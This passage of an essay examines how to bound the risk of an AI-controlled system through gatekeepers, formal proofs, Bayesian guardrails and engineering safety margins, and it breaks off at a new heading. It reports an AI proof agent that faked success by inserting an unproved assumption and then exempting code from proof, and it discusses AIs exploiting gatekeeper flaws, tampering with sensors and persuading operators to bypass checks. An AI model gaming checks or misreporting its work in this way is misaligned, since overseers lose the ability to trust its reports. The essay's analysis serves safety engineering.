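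Govindavajhala and Appel (2003) measured this effect in *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine*. They studied Java, which runs untrusted programs alongside trusted ones in the same memory and separates them by checking each program before it starts. Researchers had proved the checking rules sound, assuming that the computer carries out its instructions correctly. Stray radiation occasionally flips a bit in memory, which breaks that assumption.

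An earlier study had found that a random memory error would compromise an ordinary remote-login program about 0.1% of the time. Govindavajhala and Appel wrote a program that passed every check and then filled the memory with data arranged so that almost any error would help it. A single flipped bit in its memory gave it control of the whole Java system about 70% of the time. The attack did not make errors more frequent, so P(not A) was unchanged, but P(X | not A) rose several hundredfold. That ratio is only rough because the two figures come from different programs.

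An attacker may be able to raise P(not A) too. Govindavajhala and Appel caused memory errors by heating the chips, and Rowhammer causes them through software alone. Putting the gatekeeper on a separate board also keeps the AI from arranging the data in the gatekeeper's memory.

The independence assumption also fails. Littlewood and Rushby could multiply p_A by p_B because a flaw in channel B doesn't affect the chance that channel A will fail. Now suppose channel A is an AI that sends a harmful command only once it finds a flaw in the gatekeeper, channel B. Whether A fails then depends on whether B is flawed. The AI's clean record in testing provides no assurance, and the bound rises from C + P_A × P_B to C + P_B. With Littlewood and Rushby's numbers, that is an increase from 0.002% to about 1%. P_B is still the right quantity to estimate, because their pessimistic assumption that an imperfect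 channel always fails when it is needed is accurate for such an AI.

The sum bound also still holds, but each term now has to include the chance that the attacker can make that assumption false. For example, the AI can't corrode the gauge, but it might talk the operator into bypassing the gatekeeper if it can send them messages.

Estimates of what attackers can do also go out of date, whereas a measured rate of memory errors remains a fair guide for the same chips under the same conditions. The chance that somebody will find a flaw depends on who is looking and with what tools, and both changed quickly in 2026. In July, seL4's developers fixed a critical fault that had been present in every earlier version of the kernel, in its unproved cache handling. Later that year they audited the other unproved parts and thanked Anthropic for reporting some of the problems, which it had presumably found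 with its AI models. In Anthropic's own security exercises, models broke into real organisations' systems, though nobody intended them to.

An assessor in 2020 might reasonably have thought such faults in seL4 unlikely to be found, since experts had studied the kernel for more than a decade. But that record depended on who had searched the code as well as on the code itself. By contrast, if a proof's assumptions hold, a flaw it has excluded stays excluded however clever attackers become.

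### Blocking whatever a plausible theory calls dangerous

Every calculation so far estimated the chance that a single world model was wrong. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead start with many possible models, called theories, and use the data to judge how plausible each one is. The gatekeeper blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too high a risk of harm.

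The theories are like a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. The majority may outvote the member who is right, so the safe choice is to follow the most worried member, whose estimate of the risk is at least as high as the correct one. But some members are less credible than others, so the method ignores theories that fit the data too badly.

Each theory τ begins with a prior probability P(τ). Bayes' rule then raises the probability of theories that predicted the observations well and lowers the rest, which gives the posterior probability P(τ | D) after data D. List the theories from the most probable to the least. Choose a number α between 0 and 1, and keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the total for itself and everything above it on the list. Call the set of theories kept S. If τ\* is the true theory and α < δP(τ\*), then with probability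 at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action,

P(harm | τ\*) ≤ the highest P(harm | τ) for any τ in S

The proof starts from the fact that data generated by the true theory rarely count heavily against it. One can show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δP(τ\*), which is more than α. The total posterior for any part of the list is at most 1, so when this bound holds, the true theory always stays in S.

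Suppose the data leave three theories about the tank: the gauge is accurate (probability 0.98), the gauge reads 0.3 m low (0.019), or a neighbouring tank is draining into this one fast enough to cause a flood (0.001). The gauge shows 9.75 m, and the AI sends a command for full power. If the gauge is accurate, the level will reach 9.95 m, which is safe, but under either of the other theories the tank will overflow. The average risk of overflow is 2%, so a gatekeeper that used the average and accepted risks up to 5% would pass the command. With α set to 0.01, the low-gauge theory stays in S, so the cautious gatekeeper blocks the command. The neighbouring-tank theory drops out of S because its probability is too small.

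The guarantee therefore depends on the choice of α, and the right choice depends on the prior probability of the true theory, which nobody knows. There is no guarantee if the true theory is not among those considered. The engineers no longer have to rely on one model, but somebody still has to include a theory that accounts for the neighbouring tank. Bengio and colleagues also have a result without α that uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. This result requires the observations to be independent samples from one fixed distribution, and it holds only after an unspecified amount of data.

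The drawback is that a cautious guardrail rejects many actions. Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simple game in which an agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 turns, but a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion and ended the game. There were 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, so α would have to be below 0.00001 for a 99% chance of keeping the true one. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but got very little reward. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. At settings in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that simply averaged over the theories.

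Small risks also accumulate. In the same game, an agent that accepted a 10% risk on each of 25 turns would have a 93% chance of dying. If every command carried the maximum risk, a tank gatekeeper that makes a decision every second could accept a risk of only about 3 × 10⁻¹³ per command to stay within 10⁻⁹ per hour. With a threshold that low, almost any doubt in S would stop the pump.

The method has some resistance to an adversary because the inequality covers every action at once, so an agent can't escape it by searching for an unusual action. Tampering is a harder problem. An AI might interfere with the equipment that records harm instead of avoiding harm. The theories "the floor is wet" and "the sensor reports a wet floor" make identical predictions until someone first tampers with the sensor, so the data can't distinguish them before then. If α is small enough, S will probably contain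 both theories, and if the true one counts tampering as harm, the gatekeeper can block the first attempt.

All of this assumes that a computer can calculate the probabilities exactly. It can't for realistic theories, so Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate the probabilities with neural networks. One open problem they list is that the agent might learn to find loopholes in those approximations. It would then be exploiting the difference between the estimated risk and the exact value, which the theorem doesn't cover.

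### Chance or worst case

A probabilistic threat model assigns a chance to each thing that might go wrong. A worst-case model allows anything within stated limits and requires the system to be safe regardless. The tank's theorem is of the worst-case kind with respect to the AI, because it covers every sequence of commands. Treating the gauge this way would mean never running the pump. The choice depends mainly on whether anyone can select the outcome:

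| What might go wrong | Suitable model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The gauge drifts | A measured rate | Nobody chooses when it happens |
| Radiation flips a bit on the gatekeeper's own board | A measured rate | The AI can't prepare the memory to exploit it |
| A bit flips in memory that the AI's program can arrange | Measured rate of flips, worst case for the result | The AI can make almost any flip useful |
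| The AI sends an unusual command | Worst case | The AI chooses the command |
| The compiler has an unknown bug | A chance that the bug exists, worst case if it does | The AI may find it |
| The operator bypasses the gatekeeper | A rate, or worst case if the AI can talk to the operator | Persuasion is not random |

Even with a worst-case model, we must still estimate how likely the attacker is to exceed the model's stated limits. Govindavajhala and Appel's program followed every rule covered by the soundness proof, but its attack succeeded through an event that the proof had excluded.

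Aircraft designers combine the two approaches. The FAA tells them to assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to show that the result would not be catastrophic. Probabilities then apply mainly to combinations of failures. The tank's engineers could likewise suppose that each of the ten assumptions is false in turn and check that something else would still keep the floor dry. A flood would then require at least two false assumptions. There are 45 possible pairs, and if the assumptions were independent, each pair would have a one-in-a-million chance of being false together, so the bound would fall from 1% to less than 0.005%. Against an attacker, the engineers could use that figure only if they also showed that whatever makes one assumption false can't be used to make a second one false.

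## Can AI make full-stack proofs affordable?

Each layer that engineers prove correct removes at least one term from the sum that bounds the tank's risk. They have seldom proved the lower layers of the stack because the work is slow. The proof of seL4 alone took about 20 person-years. In 2026, AI models began writing proofs longer than seL4's in weeks, so labor may soon stop being the main obstacle to proving a gatekeeper together with everything under it.

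### Why nobody has to trust the prover

A proof kernel checks each proof mechanically, so the AI that writes the proofs doesn't have to be honest or even very good at it. An AI could now suggest invariants, which took most of the labour on seL4. If it proposes a false invariant, a sound kernel will reject every attempt to prove it, and only computing time is lost. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) bases much of its case for AI-written proofs on this difference between finding a proof and checking one.

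In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark for vericoding, in which a model receives only a formal specification and has to produce a program with a proof that the program meets it. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, and off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny's automatic solvers fill in many small steps that a Lean proof has to contain, which probably explains part of the gap. Ammann cites the benchmark results in ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals.

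People have since used AI to prove things about real software. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, used general-purpose models to translate the compression library zlib into Lean. As Ammann recounts, the team then proved that for every file x

decompress(compress(x)) = x

A program with this property can't damage any file, but two programs that returned their input unchanged would have it too. A person who wanted smaller files would need to notice that the equation doesn't require compression.

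### The proofs of autumn 2026

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes Anthropic's proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which together are 900 times as long as seL4's 2009 proof. Length is a poor measure of achievement, because a proof about machine code covers many more small steps than one about source code, and an AI has little reason to be brief. A better sign is that, according to Anthropic, the work found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, even though Google's OSS-Fuzz project continually tests these libraries with unusual inputs.

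The proofs cover versions of the libraries that few people use. Anthropic and its partner Theorem compiled the libraries for RISC-V processors and combined them with musl, a small version of the standard C library. Most people run them on x86 or Arm processors with a larger version called glibc, as Leip points out and Anthropic's team acknowledges.

Leip's own project deals with x86 and glibc. On the project's target processor, glibc's routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the musl routine for RISC-V has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. The project began in mid-September 2026 and had a theorem about a complete program by the end of October. The theorem assumes that the processor matches the one in the developers' test machine, that Linux never refuses certain requests for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. It also allows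 the program to crash before its main part begins. A gatekeeper with such a theorem would be safe only if the pump stayed off until the gatekeeper was running.

The most ambitious of these proofs concerns the messaging service Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Google used AI agents to prove security properties of the machine code compiled from Signal's main library for 64-bit Arm processors. One agent wrote specifications under human guidance. Other agents then searched for proofs without supervision, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's proof kernel had checked it against the approved specification.

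Their theorems include forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, meaning that a conversation can become secret again after a theft. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), which announced the work, gives the total only as over three million.

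The German news article *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the process took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1% of the code base. The team also put two old, fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure, which is decent evidence that the specifications were strong enough to catch real bugs. However, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team analysed only a test program for one-to-one messaging, which leaves out much of the library.

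All three projects remove the compiler from the trusted computing base, but their proofs stop at the ISA. None of them joins its software theorem to a proof about a processor, which the light switch's developers did by hand.

### Defects that proof did not catch

A smaller project shows more clearly what such proofs can miss. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote encryption routines, network protocols and a messaging client in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for proof. A tool called GNATprove breaks the question of whether a SPARK program is correct into small statements, called proof obligations, and passes them to automatic solvers. The code, including one human-written component, came to 77,700 lines with 49,280 proof obligations. The human supervisor wrote none of the agents' code or proofs.

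Three of the modules together needed about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI model fees. One was FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Supervising the agent on that module took about six hours, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work, or 40 times as long. Philipp lowers the ratio to 20 after counting the time spent on review and on preparing the agent's instructions. The comparison rests on one module and one developer, and Philipp calls it illustrative only.

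Most of the proofs were also much weaker than seL4's. GNATprove showed that a few components, mainly standard encryption and hashing routines, compute the right function. For FrodoKEM and the network protocols, it showed only that the code has no run-time errors, such as reading past the end of an array. If the tank's gatekeeper had only this kind of proof, an agent could have written 0.02u where the rule requires 0.2u, and every proof obligation would still have passed.

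Something very similar happened with FrodoKEM, a scheme that packs a message into a list of numbers. The number of bits packed into each number depends on the security level. The agent's code always packed two, which is correct only at the lowest level. The code passed the official test cases at that level and failed them at the higher ones. Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but the proof doesn't seem to have included any specification of the packing.

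In SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, both sides compute their encryption keys by hashing four items in a fixed order: a shared secret K, a fingerprint H of the opening exchange, a letter X and a session number. The agent swapped H and X. All the obligations passed and the opening exchange seemed to work, because neither depends on that order. But when Philipp tried the program with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, the first encrypted message failed. If both ends had run the agent's code, they would have computed the same wrong keys and communicated without error.

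Philipp lists two further limits of proof, different in kind from these defects. The first is timing leaks. Philipp checked some of the routines for these with measuring tools, which can find a leak but can't prove there is none. The second is that some true statements were too hard for the automatic solvers. The agent proved those with the proof assistant Isabelle, so they took extra work but let no error through.

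The agent also cheated when it could not prove some obligations in an early module. It inserted a command that makes GNATprove assume a statement without proof, and reported success. After a person noticed, Philipp forbade the command for that purpose, and the agent then began marking pieces of code as exempt from proof. Exemptions can't be banned outright, because code that communicates with the network legitimately needs them. Someone therefore has to inspect the tank's gatekeeper for assumed statements and exempt code before trusting a report that all obligations were proved.

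### Asking a second AI

Philipp caught the packing and key errors using tests or software that other people had written. Another option is to have a separate AI write the tests. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) compared tests written by the agent that built a program with tests written by a second agent that had not seen the builder's conversation. They inserted 46 faults across three small web services and ran everything five times. The study involved no formal proofs, but the agents, like specification writers, had to decide what a correct program should do.

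The builder's tests caught 85% of the inserted faults on average, and the second agent's caught 95% when it wrote some tests before seeing the code and more afterwards. The builder had usually implemented the difficult cases correctly but not tested them. A second agent from a different company did no better than the builder, though Sion and April couldn't tell whether the company or the model's ability made the difference with one pair of models.

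Between 0.7% and 2.3% of the second agents' tests were false oracles, meaning tests that reject a correct program. Most of these required something that the specification had left open. If an AI wrote a formal specification of 100 clauses and got 1% of them wrong, one clause would be wrong on average. The analogy is rough, because a false oracle can be noticed when it rejects good code, while a clause that is too weak lets bad code through unnoticed.

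Sion and April had at first measured the rate of invalid tests at 7% to 11%. Most of that came from their own test software, which ran some tests without the inputs they needed and counted them as failures. They discovered this after a builder agent rejected the complaints and correctly explained what was wrong. IronFleet's build tool had made the more dangerous mistake of counting a crash as a success.

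### ARIA's eight projects

ARIA is testing whether AI-written proofs hold up when people try to break the result. In the May 2026 call, Ammann offered £20 million for three to six "blue teams", which build and prove security software, and one independent "red team", which attacks it. ARIA now funds eight projects with £22 million, according to Ammann. The projects range from containing AI agents, a gatekeeper's job, to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

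Work runs in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building a component and proving it correct, the red team attacks it for one week, and the last week is for reviewing the methods and the next target. The red team can watch the blue teams' work throughout, so it knows which assumptions each proof makes before the attack begins. No organisation may serve on both sides. ARIA requires the blue teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can look for the kind of gap that Philipp found in SSH.

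The call's examples of suitable targets include an SSH server's outer layer, which would have to withstand arbitrary input from an attacker who has not logged in. Another is the software that decides which devices may join a private network and which machines each can reach. It would have to keep enforcing the access policy as people add devices, replace keys and withdraw permissions. The proof would assume that the network's encryption works and that each device's identity is genuine.

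Projects were due to start in September 2026 and finish in November 2027. On that timetable, the first cycle would have ended in late October, but ARIA has not yet published any results on its programme page. The call is still open, and Ammann's team reviews new proposals every quarter.

### The defender's advantage

Ammann expects proofs to reverse the usual imbalance in computer security, where a defender has to close every hole but an attacker needs only one. The argument applies to attacks that consist of sending bits through wires, described as "pure cyber" in the call. Such an attack puts a program into a state its designers did not intend. If people can specify the intended behaviour and prove that the program never departs from it, the attacker has no unintended state to exploit.

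A footnote to the call excludes four kinds of attack from this argument: social engineering (tricking people), misconfiguration, tampering in the supply chain, and physical side channels. Ammann estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. That may be too high, because the description of the estimate lists phishing, other social engineering and supply-chain attacks as subtracted, but not misconfiguration or physical side channels. Attackers would also switch to the excluded kinds of attack once the others were blocked, so the savings would be smaller than the estimated share.

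These exclusions are serious for a gatekeeper. An AI could persuade the tank's operator to bypass the gatekeeper. Anthropic's models reached the open internet during their tests because someone had misconfigured the machines, and proving every program on those machines correct would not have contained the models. Still, preventing a third of a cost that runs to trillions of pounds a year would be a large benefit, and Ammann says that defenders need other protections for the rest.

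### Where the trust moves

When AI writes the proofs, people have to trust the text that the proofs refer to. For Signal, this was about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics, which is 1/250 the length of the proofs but three times the length of seL4's C code in 2009. At 50 lines an hour, a careful reader would need about three months of full-time work to read it.

Part of that text describes the processor. Ammann notes that for most processors the only official description of the instructions is a prose document hundreds of pages long, with ambiguities that become visible when two chips behave differently. The rules for when one core can read what another has written to memory are still a research problem. An AI can turn such a document into logic quickly, but if it reads an ambiguous sentence differently from the chip's designers, all the proofs built on that logic will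 be about a slightly different machine. Joining the software proof to a proof of the chip's design would expose the mistake, but only companies with access to the design could do that for a commercial Arm or x86 chip.

The proof kernel also matters more. If a flaw in it lets someone prove 0 = 1, they can prove any other statement, including "the level never exceeds 9 m". An AI search keeps whatever the kernel accepts, and nobody reads the millions of lines of proof afterwards. Such a flaw gives a short proof of a difficult theorem, so the search may use it without any intention to deceive, much as Philipp's agent used the command for assuming statements.

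Ammann therefore expects the pressure on proof checkers to keep growing, and lists proving them correct among the targets ARIA would fund. Those proofs would also need to be checked, preferably by a different checker. Running every proof through a second, independent checker, as a colleague suggested for Cohn's proofs, would be cheaper than proving a checker correct. The engineers should also keep the approved specification where the proving agents can't edit it, because an agent could change 10 to 11 in the theorem more easily than it could find a bug in Lean.

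### Was cost ever the problem?

Optimists like Ammann think some layers remain unproved only because proving them was too expensive, and that each layer AI proves will rule out a whole class of attacks. A sceptic would reply that more labour can't settle the important assumptions. Andrew Dickson's doubts about world models, for example, concern what anyone can know about a physical system, and would remain even if proofs were free.

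Both are right about different parts of the tank's gatekeeper:

| Assumption | What cheaper proofs could do |
|---|---|
| seL4's boot code, assembly code and cache handling are correct | Prove them, given a detailed enough model of the processor |
| The drivers for the gauge and the pump are correct | Prove them against the devices' specifications |
| The compiler made no mistake | Remove the assumption by proving the machine code |
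| The chip obeys its instruction set | Prove its design, if the maker publishes it or does the work |
| The proof kernel is sound | Prove it with another checker, while AI search makes any remaining flaw more dangerous |
| Memory changes only when a program writes to it | Nothing; engineers have to measure the chips or choose another kind |
| The gauge reads true and the pump obeys | Nothing |
| Water enters only through the pump | Nothing |
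| "Never above 10 m" keeps the floor dry | Reveal some gaps, by testing what follows from the rule |

The rows near the top are important because seL4's critical fault of July 2026 and most of the faults in the distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied were in unproved code that more labour could have covered.

Failed proofs can also reveal unlisted assumptions, as they did for the water-treatment code and for Lau and colleagues' leakage contract. If an attempt costs a few euros instead of taking a few months, engineers can make many more of them. They can also repeat the proof after every change to the software, which was seldom practical by hand. Failed proofs still can't reveal everything missing from the tank's model, because there is no lower-level description to check the model against.

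Suppose the ten assumptions behind the tank's theorem each have a 0.1% chance of being false, and AI-written proofs eliminate the five that concern software and chip design. The upper bound on the risk of a flood falls from 1% to 0.5%. If the gauge instead has a 1% chance of being wrong and the other nine assumptions stay at 0.1%, the same proofs lower the bound from 1.9% to 1.4%. In that case, the owner would do better to buy a second gauge.

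Whether a full-stack proof is affordable therefore depends on the size of the system. For a gatekeeper like the tank's, which runs on its own small board, the software could probably be proved correct for a modest sum today, and the board could use one of the small processors that researchers have already proved correct. Nobody has yet shown that the same can be done for the servers that run large AI models.

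## Why do engineers rely on safety margins instead?

Civil engineers use plenty of mathematics, but Murray and van Oorschot observe that nobody describes a bridge as "proved". Its designers calculate the load on each part and then make the part stronger than the calculation requires. This practice is much older than formal verification, and the extra strength often protects the bridge even when the calculation was wrong. The tank's owner can similarly stop the pump while the liquid is still well below the rim.

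### Wings, ropes and floors

A safety factor is usually the load at which a part would fail, divided by the largest load that engineers expect it to carry. EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads* (2016), part of the European rules for large aeroplanes, defines the limit load as the largest expected load. The structure must withstand the ultimate load, which is the limit load multiplied by the safety factor. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets the factor at 1.5 for large aeroplanes, and its online edition, the eCFR, sets the same factor for large helicopters. In 2006, Airbus bent an A380 test wing until it broke at only about 145% of the limit load, so Airbus had to strengthen the wing.

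The safety factor of 1.5 used for aircraft came from experience rather than theory. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* (Zipay, Modlin and Larsen) traces it to the US Air Corps, which adopted it in 1930 and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. The factor had been nominally 2 in the early 1920s, but aircraft with an implied factor of 1.5 were flying safely. Some spacecraft use 1.4.

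Lifts have much larger factors. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Factors of Safety for Suspension Wire Ropes* defines the factor for a lift's ropes as the breaking strength of one rope times the number of ropes under load, divided by the greatest load on them all. Four ropes that each break at 40 kilonewtons and together carry at most 20 kilonewtons have a factor of 4 × 40 / 20 = 8. The minimum for special access lifts is 7, according to the department's *Factor of Safety Suspension Means*. An aeroplane built to that standard would probably be too heavy to fly, but thicker ropes cost a lift's owner little.

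For buildings, engineers often split the safety factor into parts. Under the European standards, they typically multiply a building's own weight by 1.35 and the load from people, furniture or wind by 1.5, because the weight is easier to predict. They also divide the strength of reinforcing steel by 1.15 and that of concrete by 1.5. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, regard such rules as methods for making decisions with incomplete data, and meeting them does not itself make a building safe.

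The tank needs a margin rather than a factor. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) explains that a margin is added and a factor is multiplied, and gives the minimum distance between aircraft in flight as an example of a margin.

### What the extra strength is for

Hansson lists five sources of failure that safety factors are meant to compensate for. Zipay and colleagues, who are NASA engineers, take a much narrower view of the factor of 1.5:

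| Source of failure (Hansson) | Example in the tank | Does the aircraft factor cover it? (Zipay and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier loads than foreseen | Someone fits a stronger pump | Yes, this is its main purpose |
| Weaker material than foreseen | The wall bulges and the rim drops | No, apart from parts slightly thinner than the calculation assumed |
| Imperfect theory of the failure | The model ignores waves | No, the analysis has to be correct |
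| Unknown kinds of failure | Something nobody has thought of | Only if the result is an unexpected load |
| Human error | A technician measures the rim height wrongly | No |

The central reason for using margins is the possibility of mistakes in the engineers' own understanding, which the last three rows of Hansson's list describe. Hansson points out that a calculation can't easily correct for the possibility that it is wrong. A proof covers only what its model includes, but extra strength can help with a mistake nobody has identified, because a beam that can carry twice its expected load will hold if the load turns out 30% higher, whatever the reason.

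Zipay and colleagues call it "serendipitous" when a wing's extra strength lets it survive a misdrilled hole. They worry that people will count on the same extra strength twice. Suppose a manufacturer accepts metal that is 20% too weak because the wing has a safety factor of 1.5. The real factor is then 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, and a gust that produces 1.3 times the limit load will break the wing.

In 1966, turbulence near Mount Fuji loaded a Boeing 707 considerably beyond its design limit, and the aircraft broke up. In 1985, a Boeing 747 dived 30,000 feet in less than two and a half minutes, and its passengers experienced up to 5 g, but the aircraft held together. The two views are compatible if engineers handle every known problem separately and leave the margin for unknown ones.

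It is more doubtful that the margin covers human error. *Safe-by-Design in Engineering* (van Gelder, Klaassen and colleagues, 2021) reports that several studies found mistakes in design and construction to be the main causes of collapse. *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors* concludes from similar evidence that safety factors don't cover human error at all. That goes too far, because studies of collapses leave out the buildings that stayed up despite a mistake. The evidence does show that many mistakes are too large for the usual factors to cover.

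A margin also has to apply to the quantity that causes the failure. The Tacoma Narrows bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940 in a moderate wind. Its designers had made it strong enough for the steady push of a much stronger wind, but this wind made the deck twist back and forth until it tore apart. *Factors of safety* (2025), a blog post on how engineers choose safety factors, cites the bridge as an example of a previously unknown kind of failure. It also describes how years without failures persuade people that a factor is too generous and that they can reduce it.

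### Margins and probabilities

A safety factor does not determine how likely a structure is to fail. The *Lumb Lecture* (2023), a civil engineering talk at the University of Hong Kong, illustrates this with two structures that both have a factor of 1.5. Suppose the average strength is 150, the average load is 100, and strength minus load follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation of that difference is 10, the chance of failure is about one in 3.5 million. If it is 25, the chance is about one in 44.

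Hansson objects to replacing the safety factor with a calculated probability of failure, because the result depends on rare, extreme values, for which there are few measurements. For example, two standard curves, the lognormal and the gamma, can both describe a load with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Under either curve, the chance that the load exceeds 1.2 is about 15% or 16%. But a load above 2.5 is about 50 times as likely under the lognormal curve as under the gamma curve. Engineers with a few hundred measurements couldn't tell which curve was right.

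Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that the two methods complement each other. Probabilities are useful for setting priorities and judging how much a safety measure would help, as when the tank's owner compares a second gauge with another proof. But most applications involve too much uncertainty to calculate an objective probability of failure, and engineers cannot do without safety factors for dangers that have no meaningful probability.

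Current practice uses both safety margins and probabilistic analysis. Since 2017, engineers who assess Dutch flood defences have been able to use either partial safety factors or a full probabilistic analysis (Schweckendiek and Slomp, 2018, *Risk-based safety standards and safety assessment tools in the Netherlands*). Vrouwenvelder (2014) notes in *Reliability based structural design* that a probabilistic analysis should in principle account for every uncertainty, yet engineers still add quality checks and design structures to survive damage.

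### The tank's margin

To add a margin, the owner replaces the 10 in the gatekeeper's original rule, m + 0.2u ≤ 10, with a lower limit, L. Suppose the gauge can read up to e metres too low, and that a reading can arrive one cycle late, after the pump has added another 0.2 m. The true level before the command is then at most m + e + 0.2, and the level after it is at most

L + e + 0.2

If the engineers expect an error of no more than 0.1 m, a limit of 9.7 m keeps the level at or below the 10 m rim but leaves no room for a larger error. If the real error is 0.3 m, the level can reach 10.2 m and the tank overflows. With a limit of 9.0 m, the same error lets the level reach only 9.5 m.

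The remaining half metre can absorb problems that nobody included in the model. Perhaps the pipe drains another 0.05 m into the tank after the pump stops, waves add 0.1 m, and the ground has settled so that one side of the rim is 0.2 m lower. Together these use 0.35 m, so the floor stays dry.

The margin leaves a tenth of the tank's capacity unused. In the encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*, Hansson observes that trees face the same trade-off. A thicker trunk survives more storms, but a tree with a thinner trunk can grow taller and get more light.

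Now suppose an attacker freezes the reading at 5 m. Any limit of 5.2 m or more permits full power at that reading, so the pump keeps running and the water reaches the rim 25 seconds after passing 5 m. Pumping at lower power would only delay the overflow, so no limit that permits pumping at 5 m can prevent it. A limit low enough to forbid pumping at 5 m would waste at least half the tank, and the attacker could freeze the reading at 3 m instead.

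The margin protects against the faulty gauge because the gauge's error is limited and a slightly larger error does only slightly more harm. The frozen gauge's error keeps growing for as long as the pump runs.

### One wrong bit

Margins suit continuous quantities such as weights, temperatures and water levels. If x is the input and f(x) the outcome, engineers want a constant K, not too large, such that

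|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ K|δ|

for any error δ that they expect. A reading that is 1 cm too low then adds at most K centimetres of water. Computer programs generally offer no such constant. One flipped bit turned the tank's stored limit of 10 into 26, and lowering the limit to 9 would not have helped, because the same flip turns 9 into 25.

The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996 because its programmers had relied on a margin of this kind. Its guidance software converted a number related to sideways speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The programmers left the conversion unprotected because they believed the number would stay far below that maximum. That was true of the Ariane 4, for which they wrote the software, but the Ariane 5 followed a different path and the number grew too large. A bridge slightly over its expected load would have sagged a little, but the guidance unit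 shut down completely. Its backup, running the same program, had just done the same, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch.

### What computing uses instead

Error-correcting memory comes closest to a margin. A common design stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data. The check bits are chosen so that any two valid patterns differ in at least four bits. After one flip, the stored pattern is one flip from the correct one and at least three from any other valid pattern, so the memory can repair it. After two flips, it may be equally close to two valid patterns, and the memory can only report an error. Three flips can defeat the scheme, and researchers have caused three at once with Rowhammer.

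A watchdog is a separate timer that cuts the pump's power unless the gatekeeper resets it every second. It protects the tank if the gatekeeper crashes or hangs, but not if the gatekeeper gives a wrong answer while still resetting the timer.

A rate limit restricts how much harm a fault can do before somebody notices. Suppose an operator checks by eye that the level is 5 m and sets a mechanical timer that allows 20 seconds of pumping. The pump can add at most 4 m in that time, so the level stays at or below 9 m even if an attacker freezes the gauge. The rate limit bounds an error that was otherwise unbounded, so a safety margin can cover it again.

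Of these substitutes, a simple backup controller matters most for AI. Lui Sha described the idea, called the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the equipment most of the time because it performs better. A simple controller that engineers can verify takes over while it can still keep the system safe. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller had a secondary controller based on the older 747's.

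The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Let the vector x describe how far the system is from its target state. For many systems, engineers can find a matrix P such that the quantity

V(x) = xᵀPx

always falls while the simple controller is in charge. They scale P so that every state with V(x) ≤ 1 is within the safety limits. If the simple controller takes over in one of these states, V keeps falling and the system never leaves the safe region. The switch therefore has to happen before V reaches 1, and switching at 0.9 would leave a margin for measurement errors.

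The safety argument depends on the simple controller, the switch and the model of the equipment. The complex controller can contain any number of bugs, so it could be an AI. The tank's gatekeeper is a very small Simplex system whose backup controller only keeps the pump off.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Another approach is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If the versions' failures were independent, two versions that each failed once in 1,000 cases would fail together only once in a million cases.

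John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9% of the time.

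If the versions had failed independently, each at its own rate, more than one would have failed in about 126 cases. That happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of them eight versions failed together. Some inputs were harder than others. For example, programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when numbers are rounded.

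The experiment showed that these programs did not fail independently, so multiplying their failure rates makes the combination look much safer than it is. It did not show that a second version is useless. Two gatekeepers written by the same AI model would probably share even more mistakes than two students' programs do.

Extra versions also divide the budget. Sha assumed that a program's failure rate is proportional to its complexity and inversely proportional to the effort spent on it. On that assumption, if a single program has a 9.5% chance of failing during a mission, three versions that each get a third of the effort and fail independently have a 17% chance of producing a wrong majority. If the single program's chance of failure is only 1%, voting reduces it to about 0.3%. Sha preferred to spend the budget on a simple backup that engineers could get right.

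### Margins that adversaries can't use up

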